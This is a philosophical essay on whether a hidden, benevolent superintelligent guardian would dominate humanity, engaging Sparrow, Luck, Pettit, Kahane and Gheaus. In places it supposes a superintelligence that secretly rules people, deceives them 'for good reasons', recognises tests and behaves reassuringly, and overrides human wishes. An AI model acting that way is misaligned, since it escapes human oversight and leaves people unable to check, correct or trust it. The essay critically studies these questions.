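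Sparrow's test doesn't distinguish between these two machines. A machine that is unable to want to harm people could also harm them if it did want to, since it lacks only the wish. To excuse it, we have to ignore wishes that its design rules out. Republicans can do this without changing their theory much. Lovett and Pettit require protection across the possible variations in what a powerful agent prefers, and a preference the agent cannot have is not a possible variation. They also say that a benevolent agent dominates because it has an "unimpaired, unhindered ability to interfere", which doesn't describe Tomas.

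A republican could object that the gentle master's character may be just as fixed as the machine's. His brain and upbringing made him what he is, and perhaps nothing could now make him want to whip anyone. If fixed motives are enough to make the machine incapable of abuse, they should be enough for him too. This is a serious objection, because designers could give a machine fixed motives in two ways. They might add a block that stops it from carrying out certain plans whatever it decides, which would make it like Tomas. Or they might build it to want good things forever, which would make it like Irene with an unusually steady character.

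The defender's best answer is that someone who gives permission must be able to refuse it. Republicans say that the kindly master's slave goes to market only with the master's permission. But if the master could not refuse, whatever happened to him or the slave, it is hard to see in what sense the slave needs his permission. This seems right to me, and it applies to both designs. It helps real masters very little, because gentle people have become cruel through grief, drink, fear or war, and no human character is fixed enough to rule out refusal. Republicans should therefore concede that a guardian that could not form the intention to interfere with some choice would not dominate anyone in that choice.

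### Sparrow's doubts and Luck's answer

Sparrow doubts that this concession would ever matter. He suspects that people could not impose such limits on a superintelligence. He is also unsure whether something with hardwired limits on its desires would be an agent, and so whether it would be "genuinely" intelligent.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers the doubt about agency with an example. Most people currently cannot form a genuine desire to torture an innocent child for fun, perhaps because of their biology or psychology, yet they are still agents. Luck concedes that this is only one desire, and that a friendly machine might have to lack so many desires that we could reasonably question its agency. He adds that philosophers do not usually think God's inability to want anything immoral is an obstacle to God's agency.

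Under Pettit's definition, Luck does not need to concede even this much. A chess program that cannot want to lose is an agent, and it would remain one no matter how many other things it could not want, as long as it had a goal and more than one way to reach it.

It is less clear who benefits from Luck's answer. Republicans hold that only agents can dominate, so if Sparrow's doubt were correct, the limited machine could not dominate anyone. On Luck's answer, the guardian is still an agent, so it can still dominate people in any choice that its limits do not cover.

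Sparrow also worries that a machine with fixed motives would have a fixed idea of people's interests, and that this idea might come to differ from their own. He compares this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and uses human beings as raw material. A less extreme example would be a guardian built by well-meaning people in 1800. They might have made it unable to act against a family's wishes and assumed that the husband spoke for the family. Two centuries later, it would still be unable to help a wife whose husband objected. The designers could have avoided this by letting it revise its idea of whose wishes count, but then it could also have changed that idea for the worse.

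### What a guardian without malice still decides

Suppose the designers make the guardian unable to act from malice, spite or greed. It still has to decide what to do about the laboratory that is developing viruses to kill crop pests, and its decision depends on which question it asks and which voting rule it applies. A guardian that wished everybody well could choose any of the options.

The guardian also has to decide whose consent counts. If a government plans to seed clouds, bringing rain to 40 million people and taking it from 3 million across the border, the guardian could quietly make the seeding fail. Most of the 43 million people in both groups would probably refuse this, though most of the 3 million would accept it. The choice will also affect people not yet born, and a kind guardian could reasonably count them or leave them out.

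The guardian then has to decide when to act. A small nudge would be enough to discourage the plan while it is still a paragraph in a student's thesis, but the plan might have come to nothing anyway. If the guardian waits until the aircraft are on the runway, the danger is certain, but stopping them would do more damage.

The guardian's decisions affect people's livelihoods and what they may study, and nobody can check or reverse them. Its power is therefore arbitrary in the republican sense, even though it would never act out of ill will. A judge who could not hate anyone or take a bribe would still dominate defendants if no law limited her sentences and no court could overrule her.

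A guardian immune to both malice and weakness of will would still act on its own opinion about what is right, which people might not share. The same problem arose when Bob kept the key to Andrea's alcohol cabinet for her own good. Being unable to act from malice does rule out some of the worst things the guardian might do. Domination comes in degrees, so republicans can say that such a guardian dominates people less than one that can do anything.

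A defender might widen the incapacity so that the guardian could not intend any intervention it believed people would refuse. This would protect people only to the extent that the guardian's beliefs about what they would refuse were accurate. Someone who is incapable of stealing can still take another person's umbrella because she thinks it is hers. The guardian also has some control over what it believes, because it chooses which question to put to the people it imagines. If it asked them about the research without mentioning itself, it would get 96% approval, and the incapacity would not stop it from intervening.

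### Rules that leave nothing to decide

To remove this discretion, the designers would have to choose the question, the voting rule, who counts and when to act, leaving the guardian only the calculations. The guardian would then look less like a ruler and more like a self-enforcing constitution, and republicans generally approve of constitutions. Lovett and Pettit report that some republicans count "appropriately designed legal or constitutional constraints" as suitable control, and these republicans might accept a rulebook built into the guardian.

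But ordinary constitutions leave a lot to decide. Pettit says that constitutions and statutes specify the basic liberties fairly abstractly, and that judges probably have to keep interpreting them to make them effective. For example, someone has to decide whether a rule that protects letters also protects emails. If the guardian decides, it acts as its own constitutional court and regains its discretion. If the rulebook already answers every possible case, the guardian must follow it even when everyone affected thinks the answer is absurd.

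A defender could reply that real constitutions contain unchangeable rules too. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect its protection of human dignity, and this hardly makes Germans unfree. But Germans can read the rule, argue about it in court and hear judges explain what it means, and the Basic Law allows the German people to replace the whole document with a new constitution. People under the hidden guardian can do none of this, because they don't know they have a second constitution.

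Luck notes that Pettit wonders in *Republicanism* whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the kind of state he recommends. Luck allows that this may be just a rhetorical device, but suggests that Pettit's intuitions may be more favourable to a superintelligent ruler than Sparrow's are. However, the state Pettit recommends has institutions that limit the arbitrary will of its officials. Pettit worried that human beings might be too weak to maintain these limits, which is no reason to think that better creatures could do without them.

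If the guardian only follows rules, the designers who wrote them may be the real rulers, depending on what they can still do. If they can rewrite the rules, they dominate everyone, and the guardian is their tool. Even if they have given up that ability, they may still gain a good deal from knowing what the rules are. Suppose the rules make the guardian wreck any laboratory that holds a certain combination of equipment. A designer who knew this could ruin a rival by having the equipment delivered to the rival's laboratory. If the rules were public, anyone could do this, but anyone could also guard against it. Secret rules therefore give the few who know them power over everyone else.

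In Tegmark's story the builders forget too, and eventually they die. Dead people can't interfere with anyone, so on Pettit's account they dominate no one. They may still have wronged later generations. A soldier who buries a mine and dies the next year has no power over the farmer who steps on it fifty years later, but he has injured her. Pettit objected that a robot governing without a will of its own would subject later generations to the will of those who introduced it. Once those people are dead, this cannot be domination as he defines it, and the objection makes more sense as a complaint about a decision that people have to live with and cannot revisit.

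Few defenders would want a guardian with no discretion, since it could not deal with dangers that its designers had not imagined. They could combine the two designs by setting strict limits in some areas and allowing free judgement in the rest. If the guardian could not alter anyone's thoughts, for example, republicans should admit that people would not depend on its goodwill for their freedom of thought. But it might still dominate them in their work and movements. The reply therefore succeeds only in the areas where the guardian has no discretion.

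### Whether anyone could know

From the valleys, the three dams look the same because their gates always stay shut. Similarly, no record of good conduct could show whether the guardian is unable to abuse people or just never chooses to. Yet if the argument so far is right, people's freedom depends on which of these is true, much as it matters whether a gun is loaded before anyone has fired it. To find out, people would have to look inside the guardian, as they would with the gun.

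People might not have to look so closely at a machine that lacked the means to do much harm. They could feel as safe as the people below Marta's rusty gates, whatever the machine wanted. A superintelligence has the means to do almost anything, so they would need evidence about what it is able to intend.

Such evidence is hard to get even about a human. When the reservoir was empty, people in Tomas's valley could offer him a lot of money to climb the tower. If he accepted and climbed, they would know that his phobia didn't protect them. If he froze on the second rung, they would have some evidence that it did, but he might be pretending. A superintelligence could probably recognise a test like this and behave in whatever way would reassure people.

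Examiners would also have to know what to look for. A test for ill will could miss a system that deceives people because it thinks it has a good reason, and the hidden guardian is supposed to act secretly for good reasons all the time.

People living under a hidden guardian cannot test it, because they don't know it is there. Even if its designers once had a mathematical proof that it could never issue certain commands, the proof would have relied on their definition of abusive commands, and in Tegmark's version of the story nobody remembers the proof.

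These difficulties concern what people can know about the guardian, and they do not show that anyone is unfree. If Tomas really can't climb the ladder, the people below his dam are safe from him, even if they have never heard of his phobia and worry about him. If somebody forged a medical certificate saying that Irene had the same phobia, the people in her valley would worry less but would be no freer. Similarly, a guardian that was incapable of interfering with some choice would leave people free in that choice, whether or not they could prove that it was incapable.

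Without evidence, people have no assurance that the guardian is incapable of abuse, so they could not reasonably rely on its incapacity when deciding whether to build it, let it stay or keep other protections in place. A defender can stipulate the incapacity in a thought experiment, but people making these decisions could not. The guardian could offer evidence by letting people examine it, but then it would no longer be hidden. Its examiners would also have to wonder whether a system that had deceived everyone for centuries was showing them everything.

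## The reply that a good ruler is worth the loss of freedom

Someone could accept the whole republican argument and still welcome the guardian. People often give up some freedom for other things they value, and a ruler that prevented wars and plagues might be worth having even if it made them its subjects. Luck makes a similar reply to Sparrow's claim that a friendly superintelligence would be our master.

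Luck compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. Most people fly despite the small risk of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few terrible days, they would stay at home whatever the odds. Sparrow thinks superintelligence is like the hijacked flight because even its best outcome is bad. Luck argues that the loss of freedom does not make the best outcome bad, so we still need to know the odds. He does not claim that building a friendly superintelligence would be good, and he thinks it may be very bad.

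### The comparison with God

Luck summarizes Sparrow as arguing that people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them, and therefore should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck then replaces the machine with God as the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of him, an agent who can do anything, knows everything and is perfectly free. Swinburne thinks such an agent must also be perfectly good, because it knows which action is best and nothing irrational can stop it from acting on that knowledge. Luck allows that this God might never intervene in the world, much like the guardian that watches for centuries without acting.

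Sparrow's reasons apply to God at least as well as to a machine. However kind God is, people have no control over what God does. God might consult people before flooding the world, but they could not overthrow God if they objected, or look God in the eye as equals. Anyone whom Sparrow convinces should therefore also want God not to exist. Luck expects this to trouble people who want there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one, and to make them reconsider the steps in Sparrow's argument.

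Republicans could accept the conclusion instead. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote "I hope there is no God!", and Luck and Ellerby (2012) discuss this remark in *Should We Want God Not to Exist?* Kahane (2011), in *Should We Want God to Exist?*, calls this attitude anti-theism and argues that it is coherent and may be correct. Anti-theists can accept that God is good, because their claim is about whether God's existence would be good. In *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, Kahane lists some of the things people would lose if God existed. They could not keep anything private from a being that knows everything, and they would be subordinates with a part to play in God's plan, without real independence or full moral equality. He does not blame God for the loss of privacy, because God cannot help knowing everything. The guardian has less of an excuse, because it could presumably choose not to watch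 people.

Kahane also distinguishes between making things worse in some respect and making them worse overall. A republican who wants God to exist can therefore say that God's rule would take away people's freedom but still be better overall. That is close to what Luck wants her to say, but she does not have to say the same about the guardian. Luck and Ellerby list some common reasons for thinking it would be better if God existed, such as divine justice, a foundation for morality, and God's own infinite value. A guardian that prevents pandemics offers much less, so she could reasonably accept the loss of freedom under God but reject it under the guardian. The comparison with God shows that domination need not be a decisive objection to a ruler, but it leaves open whether the guardian is worth having.

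Even if the guardian is good and always does the best it can, people might have been better off if nobody had built it. Kahane makes a similar point about God with invented figures. Suppose a world with God and people has a value of 10, and a world with God but no people has a value of 5. A good God would create people. But a world with people and no God might have a value of 14, and God cannot choose that world. Unlike God, the guardian might be able to remove itself, so if it is good and stays, it presumably thinks leaving would do more harm. But leaving might be harmful only because people have come to depend on the guardian, and that would not have been a reason to build it.

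Even someone who thinks humanity needs a guardian can hope that there isn't one. Luck and Ellerby imagine a man who believes that his sister will almost certainly die without an expensive drug. He is ready to spend their savings on it, but he hopes she will recover without ever taking it. Someone might similarly hope that people will learn to prevent their own disasters, while thinking it unlikely.

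### Two futures

Luck's main argument against wanting complete freedom compares two imaginary futures. In both, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and uses it to develop technologies that transform human life. Despite the machine's efforts, these technologies make people extremely decadent. They come to fear losing their luxuries and decide to attack every civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the machine is able to act against human interests and stops the attack.

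The machine that can stop the attack dominates people, but Luck thinks the future with that machine is the better one. He admits that this future is not better for humanity, given humanity's interests at the time. He concludes that we should want a superintelligence that never acts against our interests for the wrong reasons, rather than one that never acts against them at all.

Most people would probably agree with him about which future is better. But humanity builds a superintelligence in both, and the danger comes from technologies that people developed with its help. If they had never built one, they might not have been able to attack anybody. The comparison is therefore a reason to prefer one machine to the other, but not to prefer either to no machine. A defender could reply that people might eventually invent the same weapons without help, and then nothing would stop them. That is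 possible, but the argument would then depend on a forecast about human technology.

It is also unclear whether the hidden guardian would stop the attack. It acts only when it judges that people would consent, and these people have just decided to attack. To save the other civilisations, it would have to count those civilisations' consent too, or ask what human beings would want if they were less decadent. In the second case, it would be deciding which human values need correcting. Defenders who want a guardian that reliably prevents atrocities have to let it override what people want, and then they can no longer reassure people that it does only what they would agree to.

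Luck argues more generally that if the only way to stop terrorists or a rogue nation from committing an atrocity is to interfere with them in ways they cannot control, then arguably someone should dominate them. Republicans can agree about the interference but deny that it usually requires domination. Police who arrest a bomber interfere with him, but in a well-run republic he had the same say as everyone else over the laws they are enforcing, and a court can release him if they have the wrong man. Luck's decadent humanity is a harder case, because no human court or electorate would restrain it. Even so, the planned attack justifies only stopping that attack, not holding a permanent and secret power over everything else people do.

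A defender might answer that the power to stop a fleet must exist before the fleet sets out. This is true, just as societies need fire brigades before a fire starts. But a machine that exists to protect other civilisations does not need power over people's marriages or research grants. It also does not need to hide, and might do better in the open, because people who knew it would disable their fleet might never build one.

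### Optimal freedom

Luck concludes from the two futures that people should want to be optimally free rather than maximally free. The right kind of ruler would give them as much freedom as it could while keeping the ability to interfere whenever that was right. It would not step in every time it could prevent a wrong, because interference itself does some harm. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette.

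Luck presents this reply as a correction to the claim that people should want to be free. It works better as an objection to the next step, that they should not want anything to dominate them. Someone can want to be free and still accept a master for the sake of something she wants more, just as she can want money and still spend it. Read this way, the reply does not challenge any of the republican argument's four premises or its conclusion that people under the guardian are unfree.

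Republicans would also question whether this ruler is optimising freedom. It gives people more latitude by interfering as little as it can, but a slave's master could do the same by thinking carefully before each order. On the republican account, optimising freedom would mean reducing the ruler's power until any further reduction would do more harm than good. Luck could accept this, since he cites Pettit's view that non-domination comes in degrees. But the hidden guardian would then be acceptable only if every part of its power was necessary, including its power over matters that have nothing to do with atrocities.

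### Parents and the least domination possible

Luck supports optimal freedom with the example of child-rearing, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus (2020). In *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, Gheaus argues that adults cannot raise children well without dominating them to some extent. Young children cannot control the adults who look after them, so she asks instead whether the adults' power tracks the children's interests. It never does so completely, because parents make many decisions on the spur of the moment and sometimes choose an outing for their own enjoyment. Preventing every abuse of this power would require watching families constantly, which would destroy the intimacy that children need. Gheaus concludes that some parental domination is justified, though still regrettable.

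Luck himself limits the analogy. He says that children's mental capabilities make them vulnerable in ways that adults are not, so benevolent domination may be permissible for children even if it is not for adults. He notes that someone could argue that humans, compared with a superintelligence, are also too immature to govern themselves, but he does not make this argument. He uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

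It does show this, but it gives little reason to expect another exception for adults. Parents' power is justified because children need close, continuous care and cannot arrange it for themselves. Adults can arrange most of their own care, and they could hardly have a close relationship with a guardian they have never heard of.

Luck also reports Gheaus's requirement that children grow up under the least dominating arrangement possible. Gheaus's explanation of this requirement counts against the guardian. She mainly objects to parents' right to keep other adults out of their children's lives. Parents can dismiss a nanny whom a child loves, or move away from a helpful neighbour, so the child depends on them for nearly all her care. Gheaus would end this monopoly, for example with compulsory day care or a non-religious form of godparenting. A child whose parents let her down could then turn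 to another adult whom they had no right to exclude.

Gheaus rejects relying on parents' virtue alone. She thinks republicans should give up some of children's other interests to make them less dominated, as long as their care remains adequate. She also wants children to make more of their own decisions as they get older. The hidden guardian meets none of these demands. People have only its virtue to rely on, cannot turn to anyone else for protection against it, and never become independent of it as children do of their parents.

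In the blog post *Having slaves and raising children*, Gheaus points out that a kind slave-owner who reads Pettit can free their slaves, whereas a parent who gave up custody to the state would hardly help the child. The superintelligence could free people by submitting to their control or by switching itself off. It would be in the slave-owner's position if people could manage without it, and more like the parent if they could not, although they might be helpless partly because it had always solved their problems for them.

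### One master in place of many

The guardian's defenders can also argue that republicans should want it for the sake of freedom itself. McBride (2015) explains in *Freedom as non-domination* that Pettit's theory is consequentialist, meaning that it judges institutions by their results. The state must therefore promote non-domination, and it isn't enough for it to avoid dominating people itself while employers and husbands do so. A guardian that set out to end slavery, tyranny and private abuse everywhere would have to act on the public's consent, since slaveholders would refuse theirs. But if it could succeed, it would free millions of people from cruel masters, and republicanism itself might require us to build it even though everyone would then have a kind master.

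Pettit's 1997 remark that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a republic does not support this reply. His description would fit a society of incorruptible machines that kept one another in check, but a single machine that ruled human beings would end private domination only by becoming a state that nobody controls.

Republicans can therefore answer that the guardian would replace many private masters with one universal master. As McBride points out, people who handed control of the state to a supreme court or a small group of citizens would be open to domination again. Handing it to a guardian would have the same result.

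Whether this is an argument or just a restatement of the republican view depends on how we measure domination. The table uses an imaginary country of 1,000 people, 100 of them slaves, where each person's domination is scored from 0 to 100. It compares the country without a guardian to three cases in which a guardian frees the slaves.

| Arrangement | Score of each slave or former slave | Score of everyone else | Total |
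|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 90 | 5 | 13,500 |
| Unlimited guardian, scored by its power | 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Unlimited guardian, scored by its likelihood of abuse | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Guardian that can only free slaves, scored by its power | 9 | 9 | 9,000 |

Republicans score the unlimited guardian by its power, and by that measure it makes total domination more than seven times as high. On this scoring, even people who would trade one person's freedom for another's to minimize total domination should not want the guardian. But someone who scores it by how likely it is to abuse its power reaches the opposite result, and for that person the republican reply only restates the claim that a kind master is still a master.

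Part of the answer is that a slave who has one master among many may be able to escape to a place where his master has no power, or find a protector among his master's rivals. People ruled by a universal guardian could do neither. This should persuade anyone who is not certain that the guardian will stay kind, whatever they think freedom is.

The answer is less persuasive to people who share Kolodny's ideal, which Pettit describes as having no other individual as master. That ideal concerns only individual human beings, so by that standard a guardian that got rid of every human master would be a clear gain.

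The republican scores are also awkward when the unlimited guardian frees a woman from a cruel slaveholder. Her score rises from 90 to 100, so republicans seem forced to say that she is slightly less free than before, even though she can now marry, travel and work as she likes. They can add that she is much better off, because non-domination is only one good among others, as Gheaus assumes. But then those other goods might outweigh the loss of freedom, as the guardian's defenders argue.

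Republicans could avoid this weighing by treating non-domination as a limit on what power anyone may hold, rather than a goal to promote. McBride thinks that Pettit's later work moves some way towards this, because it requires every policy to respect the principle that all citizens count as equals. McBride also suggests that republicans might develop a better theory of social justice by separating non-domination from Pettit's consequentialism. A strict limit would rule out the guardian whatever the totals were, but republicans would then have to tell the slave to wait for human liberators, even if none were coming.

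If republicans keep non-domination as a goal, they have a reason to want the guardian that can only free slaves. It reduces total domination from 13,500 to 9,000, although it slightly increases the domination of the 900 people who were never slaves. Those people could complain that they have acquired a new master, if only in a small part of their lives. The best response would be to give everyone a share in controlling the guardian.

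The case is different if an unlimited guardian already exists and nobody can remove it. It dominates everyone whether or not it acts, so if it does nothing, a slave has two masters, her owner and the guardian. Freeing her would remove the owner without adding another master. Republicans should therefore want the guardian to free the slaves, and then to help people build institutions that could keep them free without it.
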